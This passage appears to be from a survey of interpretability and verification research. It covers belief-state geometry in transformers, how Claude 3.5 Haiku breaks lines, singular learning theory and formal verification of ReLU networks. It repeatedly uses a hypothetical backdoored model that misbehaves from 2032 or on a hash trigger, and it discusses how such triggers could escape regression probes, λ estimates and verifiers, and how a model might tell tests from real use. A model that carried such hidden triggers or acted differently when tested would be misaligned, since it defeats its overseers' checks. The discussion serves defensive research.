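Their data came from hidden Markov models, which move at random among a few states and emit symbols with probabilities that depend on the state. A predictor receives only the symbols, so the best it can do is keep a probability for each hidden state and update it after every symbol. The list of these probabilities is its belief state.

Suppose there are two hidden states, each of which persists with probability 0.9. Symbol 0 appears with probability 0.8 in the first state and 0.3 in the second. If a predictor starts from even odds and sees a 0, the probability of the first state becomes

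(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.727.

The process may then change state, so for the next step the probability is 0.727 × 0.9 + 0.273 × 0.1 = 0.682. If the next symbol is a 1, the same calculation lowers it to 0.404. Seeing the 1 before the 0 would have given 0.505, so a predictor that only counted the symbols would lose information.

Both steps fit into one formula. Let η be the list of probabilities, and let T⁽ˣ⁾ be a table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a process in state i emits x and moves to state j. The new belief state after seeing x is ηT⁽ˣ⁾ divided by the sum of its entries. In the example, the table for symbol 0 has the rows (0.72, 0.08) and (0.03, 0.27). With even odds, ηT⁽⁰⁾ is (0.375, 0.175), and dividing by the sum, 0.55, gives (0.682, 0.318).

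With two hidden states, every possible belief is a point on a line segment. With three, it is a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. Each symbol has its own rule for moving every point of the triangle to a new place. Applying a few such rules repeatedly, in every order, can produce a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

### A fractal in the activations

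One process that Shai and colleagues used, Mess3, has three hidden states that each persist from one step to the next with probability 0.9. Each state emits its own letter 85% of the time. They trained a four-layer transformer with a 64-entry running vector to predict the next letter in sequences of up to ten letters, without showing it the hidden states.

They then ran it on every possible sequence. For each one, they recorded the activations a after the last layer and calculated the correct belief state b. They used ordinary linear regression to find a table W and a list of constants c that brought Wa + c as close as possible to b. This map has only 195 adjustable numbers, but its outputs for all the sequences formed the predicted fractal when plotted.

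Regression can produce apparent structure by accident, so the researchers ran controls. The fractal emerged gradually during training, which means the architecture alone doesn't create it. A regression fitted to 20% of the data worked nearly as well on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled the correct beliefs among the sequences, the regression still had the same fractal as its target, but it sent every point to the middle of the triangle.

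Mess3 has a weakness as a test. Its belief states are a linear function of the next-letter probabilities, so a network that represented only its next prediction would show the same fractal. The researchers therefore also used a process that emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The first bit doesn't affect the odds for the second, but a predictor has to remember the first bit to get the third right. Distances between the correct beliefs explained 95% of the variation in distances between points in the transformer's fitted representation, while distances between next-bit predictions explained only 31%.

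This second shape appeared only when the researchers joined the activations of all the layers, and they infer that the network spreads the belief state across layers. That may be right, but a regression over several layers can also assemble a quantity that the network never assembles in one place. The theory doesn't require a linear representation either. Someone has built a transformer by hand that solves the three-bit task perfectly without one, so the linear shape reflects what training tends to find. Shai and colleagues also didn't test how the network updates the belief state.

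The regression measures how well the activations predict the belief state, but not how much of the activations the belief state accounts for. The fractal lies in two of the 64 dimensions, so a network that used some of the other 62 for a hidden trigger could score just as well. A compact proof would need a limit on how those other dimensions could affect the output, which the regression doesn't provide.

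### How Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines

Nobody knows the process that generates ordinary text, but we can identify some of the quantities a language model needs. Emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of a fixed maximum width. To predict where such a line ends, a model has to compare the space left with the length of the next word, although its input is a list of tokens that doesn't include their lengths. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, worked out much of how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In one of their prompts, the limit was 50 characters and the current line had reached 42. The next word, "aluminum", needed ten characters, including the space before it and the full stop after it, so the model predicted a line break.

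The researchers rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. For each position in a line from 1 to 150, they averaged the running vector in an early layer over all the tokens that ended there. The 150 averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of the variation among them. (Mathematicians call such a curve a one-dimensional manifold, because a single number is enough to say where on it a point lies.)

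At each line break, the model also records the width of the line that just ended, on a similar curve. Certain attention heads, units that work in parallel within an attention layer, compare this width with the current position in the line. Their weights rotate the curve for the current position so that each position lines up with a slightly larger width. Such a head attends strongly to the previous line break when only a few characters remain. One head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining, but several heads with different offsets can tell them apart. Later layers represent the space remaining and the length of the likely next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

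Interventions support this account. Deleting the main directions of the position curve from an early layer made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. Gurnee and colleagues also replaced the average activations for position 42 with those for other positions. Swapping just the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

The account also helped them find a new kind of error. Some of the counting heads attend to the string "@@", which marks positions in listings of changes to computer code. When they inserted it into the prose prompt, the heads attended to it as well as to the previous line break, and this disrupted the model's prediction of a line break. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and most of the few that seriously disrupted the prediction also looked like code. Sharkey and colleagues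 want explanations to predict behaviour on unusual inputs, and few studies of large models have managed this.

### Why a curve works better than a straight line

A linear probe can read the position in the line from Haiku's activations almost perfectly, but this doesn't show that the model stores the position as a length along one direction. Storing it that way would make it difficult to compare with the line width, because an attention score is a dot product, and for two quantities stored along the same direction it is essentially their product. Position 42 would score 2,100 with a width of 50 and 4,200 with a width of 100, although the wider line has far more room left.

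The comparison is easy on a circle. Suppose position i is at an angle of i degrees and width k is at k degrees. If a head rotates the position by 5 degrees, the dot product of the two is cos(k − i − 5), which is largest when exactly five characters remain. Nanda's transformer used this kind of calculation for clock addition.

A single circle barely distinguishes nearby counts. Its score is 1, the maximum, when five characters remain and still 0.985 when 15 do. Adding a circle that turns 5 degrees per character and another that turns 20 makes the total 3 when five characters remain and 0.69 when 15 do. These speeds are only illustrative. Three circles take up six dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues found that waves describe the real curve nearly as well as the best possible directions do.

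A curve also helps keep neighbouring positions distinct. On a straight line, 150 evenly spaced positions would need vectors of very different lengths, but transformers repeatedly rescale their vectors to a standard size. Points on a curve can all have about the same length and still be far enough apart to distinguish 41 from 42.

The researchers call this approach "expensive in researcher time". Their first attempts with probes failed because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. They made progress only after they found ten features, among the ten million in a crosscoder, that tracked the position in the line. They still don't know how Haiku combines the widths of several earlier lines, or how it handles uncertainty about its count. Line breaking is also a favourable case, since it is common in the training data and a short program can check the answer.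 The researchers didn't try to explain the rest of the model, or put a limit on how much it could alter a line-break decision.

It is not clear how general the mechanism is. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* tested three open models on bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers. Similar curves appeared when the token itself determined the quantity. When the model had to combine information from several positions or extract a meaning, the representations had more dimensions or no coherent shape. For indentation, the rotation was 4 to 10 times stronger in Qwen3-4B than in the Gemma models. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, an attempt to repeat the line-break study, found that a model's size alone doesn't determine how well it predicts line breaks.

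### Deriving the shapes from text

Gurnee and colleagues found their curve by experiment. For some families of words, theorists can now calculate the shape in advance. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, began with word embeddings, simple models that give each word one fixed vector based on the words that appear near it. The vectors depend on a table with the entries

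M = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ),

where Pᵢⱼ is how often words i and j appear near each other, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are how often each appears at all. An entry is zero if the two words appear together only as often as chance would predict.

For the months of the year, each entry depends mostly on how far apart its two months are. January and February, for example, appear together about as often as November and December. Each row of the table is the previous row shifted by one place, so the table breaks down into waves, as the one for clock addition does. Karkada and colleagues proved that under this symmetry month m has coordinates cos(2πkm/12) and sin(2πkm/12) for several frequencies k. The slow waves are the strongest, so the first two dimensions show a circle, and the faster waves add ripples in the other dimensions. Historical years, which don't repeat, form an open curve with similar ripples.

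The months still formed a circle in the right order even after the researchers removed every record of two months appearing together from the data. Words such as "ski" and "beach" also follow the seasons, so the rest of the vocabulary contains enough information to reconstruct the circle.

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extended the theorem to other symmetries. In Bach's chorales, the statistics of the 24 major and minor chords stay roughly the same when the music is transposed or the chords are turned upside down. The predicted positions of the chords matched the learned ones with an average cosine of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. For stars and other celestial objects, the relevant symmetry is rotation of the sky. Embeddings trained on four astronomy books matched the prediction much more loosely, at 0.55. However, activations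 from five of seven large language models showed the expected pattern of waves on a sphere.

These results weaken one objection to the algebra experiments, that language has no exact symmetry to guide the search. An approximate symmetry can be enough, and researchers can measure it in the text. But both theorems are about word embeddings. The agreement with large language models is observed rather than proved, and the theory doesn't cover how these models change a word's vector according to context. Months and chords also have an obvious arrangement, unlike an intention to mislead someone.

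### Beliefs about many things at once

A fixed vector for each word can't represent a belief that changes with every token. But beliefs about m hidden states need m − 1 dimensions. A text that depends on just 20 yes-or-no facts has 2²⁰ possible hidden states, so beliefs about them would need about a million dimensions, more than any transformer's running vector has.

If the facts are independent, 20 separate probabilities contain the same information as a million joint ones. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) proves that beliefs which start out independent stay independent if each token updates every part separately. When that condition fails, storing the parts separately loses information. Someone who learns only that two tossed coins landed differently still gives each coin a 50% chance of heads, but those two numbers don't record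 that the coins differ.

The researchers trained transformers on five hidden processes running in parallel. They combined the five outputs into one of 432 tokens, so nothing in the data showed that there were five parts. A joint belief state needs 242 dimensions, while five separate ones need ten in total. After training, 11 dimensions captured 95% of the variation in the activations, and the five parts lay in nearly perpendicular subspaces. Unlike the 2024 regression, this result shows how much of the activations the theory accounts for, at least on average.

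The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones, so that separate beliefs no longer gave the best predictions. The networks still compressed their activations to about ten dimensions early in training. When there was a lot of noise, the activations later expanded into more dimensions. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) proves a similar theorem for two agents that respond to each other, and reports finding separate beliefs for each agent in transformers trained on such exchanges.

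### From invented letters to ordinary text

All these transformers were small and trained on artificial data. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, looked for belief states in six open language models with up to nine billion parameters. They prompted the models with 20,000 letters from one of 40 hidden Markov models, most of them newly invented. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters. After that, a linear map from the activations at the best layer recovered the belief states with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99. (R² is the share of the variation that a fit explains.)

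Those scores overstate the evidence, because activations from much simpler letter sequences also predicted the beliefs surprisingly well. The extra accuracy on the real sequences is more informative, and it tended to be larger for the processes where the theory predicted it would be. The researchers also inserted a different belief into the activations for the last ten letters. The models then predicted the next letter that matched the inserted belief, but not when the inserted belief was random. However, every belief state includes a next-letter prediction, and Balcells and colleagues can't rule out that this part alone produced the effect.

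If testers could insert beliefs, they could test the model that misbehaves from 2032 onwards without faking evidence of the date, such as a newspaper. But Balcells and colleagues fitted their map to thousands of positions where they could calculate the correct belief, and testers have no such examples from 2032.

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) kept a known hidden state but made the text more realistic. A language model wrote ordinary prose while Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight unrelated directions. The directions were assigned places on a ring, and the active one occasionally switched to one of its two neighbours. A new transformer with 110 million parameters, trained only on the resulting text, tracked the active direction with an R² of 0.49. A second transformer, trained on text in which the direction could jump anywhere on the ring,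 reached 0.41, so much of the first transformer's score came from recognising each direction's effect on the text.

Jerpelea also tested whether the eight directions themselves form a ring in the new model's activations, separately from how it represents its uncertainty. They seemed to at first, but the activations might just have retained information about the previous direction, which was always a neighbour. He therefore repeated the analysis using only text from before the first change. The ring no longer stood out in the main dimensions, but the true circular order still fitted best of the 2,520 possible ones. In the second transformer, the true order's fit was unremarkable. The order in which hidden states follow one another can therefore affect how a model arranges them, which word statistics alone wouldn't explain.

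The evidence is much weaker for existing models and ordinary text. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched one layer of Gemma-2-9B for groups of features that form a triangle or a similar shape with more corners, and found 13 candidates. In five of them, position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did. None of three randomly assembled groups passed this test. An experiment that pushed the activations towards different corners supported only one of the five. Its corners seemed to correspond to grammatical person, though one corner was hard to identify.

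Levinson calls the results preliminary because nobody has a list of the hidden states behind ordinary text to check them against. A reviewer looking for a model's internal estimate of whether it is being tested could at least label some texts as tests and others as real use. But the model might distinguish more than those two situations, and no theory yet predicts how many corners the shape should have.

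## Singular learning theory: reading structure from the shape of the loss

Singular learning theory studies a shape in the space of a network's weights, whereas belief states and counting curves are shapes in its activations. Every possible setting of the weights is a point in that space, the loss gives each point a height, and a trained network lies in a valley. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed the theory for statistical models in general. Researchers at Timaeus, an AI safety group, have applied it to neural networks, hoping that the shape of the valley floor reveals what a network has learned.

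### Many weights, one function

The toy network that adds ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁) computes the distance between two numbers, and it would do the same with many other weights. Doubling the weights going into the first neuron and halving the weight coming out of it leaves the output the same for every input. Any positive factor works in place of two, and the second neuron can be rescaled by a factor of its own, so the weights that compute the distance exactly form a surface. A network with a spare neuron has even more freedom, because if the weight coming out of that neuron is zero, the weights going in can be anything.

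Classical statistics assumes that a model is regular, meaning that different parameters always make different predictions and the loss curves upwards in every direction from the best setting. With enough data, the remaining uncertainty about the parameters then follows a bell curve around that setting, and the model's complexity depends only on how many parameters it has. When the loss has a flat valley floor instead, there is no single best setting for the bell curve to centre on, and counting parameters overstates the model's complexity because some of them make no difference. Watanabe's theory covers these "singular" models.

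### Measuring the valley by its volume

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted one of Watanabe's quantities to a single trained network. Let w* be a minimum of the loss, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than ε. As ε shrinks,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m − 1).

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. When m is 1, the logarithmic factor disappears, and specifying the good settings takes λ more bits each time ε halves. A low λ means many nearby settings work about equally well, so the network is simpler than its number of weights suggests.

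Suppose a model has two weights, x and y, and its loss is x² + y². The settings with loss below ε fill a disc of radius √ε, whose area is πε. So λ is 1, which is half the number of weights, as in every regular model.

If the loss is x²y² instead, it is zero along both axes. This is the loss of a tiny network that multiplies its input by x and then by y, and is trained to output zero. The settings with a loss below ε form a cross whose arms narrow away from the center. Within the square from −1 to 1, the cross has an area of 4√ε + 2√ε log(1/ε), so λ is ½ and m is 2. The logarithm appears because the two lines of zero loss intersect. At ε = 0.0001, the cross has an area of about 0.22, roughly 700 times the disc's area of about 0.0003.

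A direction in which the loss rises as a fourth power adds ¼ to λ, compared with ½ for an ordinary curved direction and nothing for an unused one. Measures based only on curvature can't distinguish a fourth-power direction from an unused one, because neither has any curvature at the minimum.

### Why more data can favour complexity

Watanabe used λ to describe a Bayesian learner, which gives every setting of the weights a probability and revises these probabilities as data arrive. The free energy F of a region is minus the logarithm of its total probability, leaving out a constant that is the same for every region. The most probable region is therefore the one with the lowest F. After n examples,

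F ≈ nL(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n.

The first term is the number of examples, n, times the average loss at the region's best setting, so it penalises poor predictions. The second penalises complexity. The third subtracts a small amount for regions with a multiplicity above 1, and the remaining error doesn't grow with n.

Because n grows much faster than log n, the loss term matters more as data accumulate. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.50 and a λ of 10, while a more complex one has a loss of 0.49 and a λ of 30. With 10,000 examples, the complex solution's first term is 100 lower but its second is 184 higher, so the learner favours the simple one. With 40,000 examples, the first term is 400 lower and the second is 212 higher, so the learner favours the complex one. The switch comes at about 20,000 examples and is sudden, because probabilities depend exponentially on F. The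 formula therefore predicts that a learner may stay with a simple solution for a long time and then jump to a more complex one.

When two solutions have the same loss, the one with the lower λ is more probable, by a factor of about n if its λ is lower by 1. *Patterning* (2026) uses this to explain which of two equally accurate algorithms a Bayesian learner would assign more probability to.

### Estimating λ

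Nobody can measure a volume directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead send a sampler wandering around the trained weights. At each step it moves downhill on a small batch of data, adds random noise, and gets pulled back towards w*. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the sampled settings − loss at w*),

where β controls how strongly the sampler favours low losses. In a steep valley, random noise raises the loss a lot, while in a flat one it hardly matters. For the loss x² + y², the sampled settings have an average loss of 1/(nβ) if the pull is negligible, so the estimate is 1, as it should be.

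Theorists know the exact value of λ for deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear functions between layers. Lau and colleagues found that their estimates of λ were accurate for such networks with up to 100 million parameters. They also trained an image classifier, ResNet18, with different learning rates, batch sizes and momentum. Settings that gave a lower λ also gave higher accuracy on test images, even though most of the networks had nearly zero training loss.

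### Stages in training

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated λ throughout the training of a language model with about 3 million parameters, two attention layers and no MLPs. Wherever the curve of λ levelled off, they marked the boundary of a stage. They then looked for changes in the model's behaviour and internal workings during each stage:

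| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | The model learned which token tends to follow which |
| 900 to 6,500 | It began to use position, and learned common sequences of three or four tokens |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Some heads came to attend to the previous token, while λ fell |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads formed |
| After 17,000 | The researchers found no significant change |

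Induction heads continue repeated sequences. If "Harry Potter" appeared earlier in a text and the model has just read "Harry" again, induction heads raise the score of "Potter". They rely on heads in earlier layers that record which token came before each position.

The researchers chose their measurements after drawing the boundaries, so some of the matches could be coincidental, but similar boundaries appeared when they repeated the training with different random seeds. Nanda and colleagues had to understand the finished network before they could define their progress measures for clock addition, whereas λ can be used to detect a change that nobody has explained yet. Wang and colleagues call this approach of following how a network's structure forms "developmental interpretability."

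A second transformer, with about 50,000 parameters, had to infer a linear rule from the examples in its prompt. Late in training, λ fell. Over the same period, the model kept improving on typical prompts but got worse on prompts with unusually large inputs, so a developer who tested only typical prompts would have missed the problem. Many weights in the model's final normalisation step, which rescales the activations, went to zero, and Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this explains part of the fall in λ.

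The free energy formula doesn't fully explain these falls. A lower λ at the same loss reduces F, but the jumps the theory describes are towards higher λ. Hoogland and colleagues call a full account of the falls an open problem.

### One head at a time

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) estimated λ for each of the 16 attention heads in the same kind of language model by letting the sampler change only that head's weights. Heads that did the same job had similar λ curves over training, so a standard clustering method could sort them by type without any information about what they did. In the second layer, heads that followed simple rules, such as induction, ended with a low λ, while those that had memorised many common sequences ended with a higher one.

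The two induction heads had almost the same λ on ordinary text, but on computer code one had a much higher λ. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head had specialised in patterns common in code. When they deleted each head in turn, the texts on which the model's predictions worsened most without this one did look more like code. They also used λ to find a circuit they hadn't known about, in which first-layer heads help a second-layer head to match nested brackets, and confirmed it by intervening on the activations.

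### Susceptibilities

A single λ measures how much freedom a component's weights have, but doesn't show which data constrain them. Susceptibilities help identify those data by measuring how the component would respond to a small change in the training data. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defined them using a method from physics, where magnetic susceptibility measures how a material responds to a weak magnetic field.

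Suppose the training data contained slightly more cases of a token y after a text x. Retraining the model for every such change would take far too long. But a change in the data only alters how probable each sampled setting is, so researchers can calculate the response from samples they already have:

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L).

Here φ is the rise in overall loss when only the chosen component's weights change, ℓ is the loss on that token, and L is the overall loss. After the researchers subtract the average response, a negative χ means that changes to the component that raise the overall loss also tend to make y less likely after x, so the component probably helps to predict y. A positive χ suggests that the component works against that prediction.

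Baker and colleagues calculated this for every head in the 3-million-parameter model, on 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets, and looked for the main patterns in the table. The strongest pattern separated the beginnings of words from their ends. The second separated the five heads of the induction circuit from the other heads in all four models they trained. This is a good check of the method, because earlier experiments had already established the circuit. However, this second pattern was faint, accounting for 1.8% of the variation in the first layer and 0.4% in the second.

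*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters. The responses fell into 510 clusters that people could interpret, such as exponents in mathematics and full stops in abbreviations. The clusters stayed coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Half of the clusters matched features that sparse autoencoders had found in a related model. This is moderate support, because sparse autoencoders don't always find the same features twice.

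### From measuring to changing

If researchers know how each training example affects a model, they can choose data to produce a desired change. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) tried this on a reward model with 9 billion parameters. Reward models score answers, and developers train chatbots to get high scores. This one gave higher scores to long and elaborately formatted answers, even when they were wrong.

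The researchers measured how each of 74,508 training examples affected the model's loss on three sets of comparisons. In the hard set, the worse answer was longer or more elaborate. In the easy set, the worse answer was plainer, and in the third set, the two answers matched in style. The researchers then weighted the examples to improve results on the hard set and worsen them on the easy set, and trained a new model on the reweighted data. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on the hard set and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on the easy set. Reweighting the examples by length alone worked far worse.

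As a side effect, the model got worse at handling harmless requests that sound dangerous, where it should prefer an answer to a refusal. Its accuracy on easy comparisons of this kind fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. The researchers traced most of the drop to a small group of examples in which the rejected answer was a short refusal, and confirmed this with a further experiment. Ordinary retraining would not have given them a list of examples to check.

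This reward model appears to be the largest on which anyone has estimated susceptibilities. The same weights also reduced the bias of a 27-billion-parameter model, but the researchers did not measure susceptibilities on it. The largest language model on which anyone has estimated λ seems to be a 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia, in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025).

### The safety argument

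Developers align a model mostly by choosing its training data and rewards. According to Timaeus's researchers, these choices shape the loss, the loss shapes the structure that training builds, and that structure determines how the model behaves on new inputs. Tests measure only behaviour, so two models with different internal structures could pass the same tests and then behave differently in use. Developers therefore need to know what structure their training produced. In the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) compares this need to the Industrial Revolution, when preventing steam engine disasters required a scientific understanding of the engines.

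The reward models illustrate part of this argument. Their overall accuracy was 66.9% before the reweighting and 66.4% after it, so that score would hardly distinguish two models that judge answers quite differently. But the researchers could already see the difference by splitting the test into easy and hard comparisons. To support the argument fully, researchers still need cases in which λ or a susceptibility reveals a problem that no available test does. Timaeus has listed detecting backdoors and measuring how easily safety training can be undone as applications to investigate.

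A backdoor that never activates on the data used to estimate λ would be hard to detect this way. In the model that changes its behaviour in 2032, the weights that control the later behaviour have no effect on today's text, so the sampler can change them a little without raising the loss. Like unused weights, they add nothing to λ. If the training data had included examples that triggered the behaviour, the branch might have affected λ as it formed, but only if someone had estimated λ on those examples.

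In 2026, researchers from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team founded Resolution, a nonprofit that looks for principled reasons to expect alignment seen in testing to carry over to situations nobody can control. Its founders say singular learning theory might provide "the knobs", meaning when to intervene in training, "but not the settings for those knobs". They hope to get the settings from other research, such as methods for supervising models more capable than their supervisors.

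### Is gradient descent Bayesian?

Watanabe's formula describes a learner that assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights, whereas gradient descent follows a single path through them. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on an analogy between the two. They cite an earlier study of small autoencoders in which both kinds of learning jumped between solutions, and λ changed suddenly at the jumps.

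Another reply is that λ doesn't depend on how training found the weights. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) studies the network by treating the neighbourhood of its trained weights as a small Bayesian model. This justifies the measurements, but it doesn't show that gradient descent will choose solutions in the order the free energy predicts. The reward model experiment is better evidence, because Wang, Donoway and Murfet used the Bayesian model to calculate how much weight to give each example, then retrained in the ordinary way. However, they had to tune the strength of the intervention by trial and error, and their linear approximation may no longer hold at the strength they used.

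### Settings and limits

Estimates of λ also depend on the sampler's settings. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) criticises the pull towards w* as an "ad-hoc localizing term" and proposes a different measure of volume that needs far fewer samples. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, found a more serious problem in Pythia-1B. With standard settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so it was no longer sampling near the trained network. When the pull was strong enough to prevent this, the samples reflected little besides the pull.

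Wang and colleagues say they can't guarantee that their values for transformers are accurate, but they believe the order is right when they compare two heads. Researchers can check samplers on networks where λ is known, as *From Global to Local* (2025) does with deep linear networks of up to about 100 million parameters. Samplers that adapt their step sizes did best. Exact values of λ are scarce outside such cases. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that always finds λ when the loss is a polynomial, but only for two weights.

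Even a perfect sampler would give inaccurate estimates, because the theorems describe the limit as nβ grows. For the loss x²y² on the square from −1 to 1, with no pull, the true value is 0.5, but the exact average gives an estimate of 0.35 when nβ is 100, 0.41 when it is 10,000 and 0.44 when it is a million. *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) proposes an estimator that combines several values of β to correct for this kind of error, and *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) develops a version of the theory for finite amounts of data.

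A large model is not guaranteed to get close to the limit. Ji and colleagues calculated how much the curved part of the loss contributes to the estimate. This contribution kept growing as the sampler became more sensitive to small losses, rising about fifteenfold for a hundredfold increase in sensitivity, with no sign of levelling off. Pythia-1B has directions of every steepness, so the estimate depends on the chosen cutoff between steep and flat.

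### Does a change in λ identify a mechanism?

λ alone can't identify a network's mechanism, because different mechanisms can have exactly the same λ. If a network has learned to add on the 113-hour clock, we can relabel its tokens so that each number a is treated as 2a. The new network still adds correctly, but a wave of frequency 14 has become one of frequency 28. Relabelling only rearranges the weights, so the two networks' loss valleys, measured on the complete table of questions, have the same shape and the same λ. Even with an exact value of λ, we would still have to look inside the network to learn which frequencies it uses.

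λ might still point to the components worth examining, and Ji and colleagues tested this in Pythia-1B on a task with a known algorithm, closing nested brackets of several types. They first used ablations and other interventions to identify a circuit of 26 components among the model's 144 attention heads and MLPs. They then measured the shape of the loss around every component at 154 points in training.

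At the end of training, ranking the components by estimated λ gave roughly the same order as ranking them by how much their deletion changed the model's predictions (a correlation of 0.64). During training, changes in the steepness of the loss around a component tracked changes in the effect of deleting it, with a typical correlation of 0.51. But most of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model, since it was still 0.50 when the researchers replaced the component's own deletion effect with the median for all components.

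Counting steep directions, which is closer to what λ measures, gave results more specific to each component. But for the 26 components of the circuit, changes in this count barely correlated with changes in importance (0.09, compared with 0.47 for other components). Ji and colleagues explain that once a component belongs to a circuit, it grows more important by acting more strongly along directions that are already steep. The count doesn't change, so a monitor that relied on it could miss a dangerous circuit gaining strength.

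The wandering sampler's estimates rose as the model learned to represent how far back the last unclosed bracket was, a change that the careful measurements missed. But when the researchers replaced the artificial strings with brackets in natural text, the correlation between λ and the effect of deletion at the end of training fell from 0.64 to 0.16. They hadn't identified the circuit for natural text, so they couldn't determine from λ alone whether the low figure reflected a different mechanism or a failure of the method.

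## Formal verification: guarantees for every permitted input

Some guarantees about a network can be proved without knowing its mechanism. In formal verification, a person chooses a set X of permitted inputs and a specification, a property every output must have. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that the network's output M(x) has this property for all x in X, or to find a counterexample, a permitted input whose output lacks it. If the verifier runs out of time first, we still don't know whether the specification holds. Most verifiers apply the same general methods to any network whose parts they support, whereas compact proofs save work by using an explanation of one particular network.

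Image classifiers are the usual test case. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, each from 0 to 255. If an attacker may raise or lower each number by at most 1, there are about 10¹⁴⁶⁶ permitted images, which a person could hardly tell apart. A proof can cover all of them, whereas sampling could test only a tiny fraction.

### Bounds and cases

The toy network that measures distance computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where x is the difference between its two inputs. Suppose x can be anything from −1 to 1 and the output must never exceed 1.5. The property holds, because the true range of the output is 0 to 1.

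The fastest way to look for a proof is to calculate the lowest and highest value that each quantity could take. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so the sum lies between 0 and 2. That bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it allows for both neurons giving 1 together, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at once. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) calls such errors "stupid mistakes", though it adds that these methods work well in practice.

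Splitting the problem into cases fixes the bound. If x is zero or more, the second neuron gives 0 and the first gives at most 1, so the sum is at most 1. If x is zero or less, the first neuron gives 0 and the second gives at most 1, so the sum is again at most 1. These two cases cover every permitted input, which proves the property. But each neuron can be on or off, which can double the number of cases. A network with 300 neurons could have 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰.

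Solvers avoid most of this splitting by using straight lines as bounds. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is never above the line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is never above (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines cancels x and gives an upper bound of exactly 1 for ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), without splitting into cases.

Lines alone can give too loose a limit. On the same inputs, ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x) never exceeds 0.5, but intervals give a limit of 1.5, and the best lines for the two neurons give 0.75. Splitting at x = 0 and drawing new lines in each half lowers the limit to 0.5. Modern solvers use this method, called branch and bound. They calculate linear bounds, split only the cases that those bounds leave undecided, and process many cases in parallel on graphics processors. A neuron that stays on, or stays off, for every permitted input never needs a split.

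### How hard the problem is

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it. But a method that always found counterexamples quickly could also be used to quickly solve every other problem whose solutions are easy to check, and nobody knows of such a method.

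One of those problems is deciding whether a logic formula can be true, which can be turned into a question about a network. Suppose A, B and C are each 0 or 1, and the formula requires "A or B or not C". The neuron ReLU(C − A − B) gives 1 if this condition fails and 0 if it holds. A network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, but ReLU(A) − ReLU(2A − 1) is zero only when A is exactly 0 or 1. The formula can therefore be true exactly when some input makes all such outputs zero.

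*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set of 100 networks that encode formulas with up to 100 variables. Four of the 13 competing tools solved all of them. NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many networks are much easier to verify.

A model whose bad behaviour depends on a hash function could well be near the worst case for verification. To prove that no permitted input triggers the behaviour, a solver would have to show that no permitted input hashes to the required string, and it would probably run out of time. A reviewer would still be better off than with testing, because the property would remain unproved instead of appearing to hold after a million clean samples.

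### From Reluplex to current solvers

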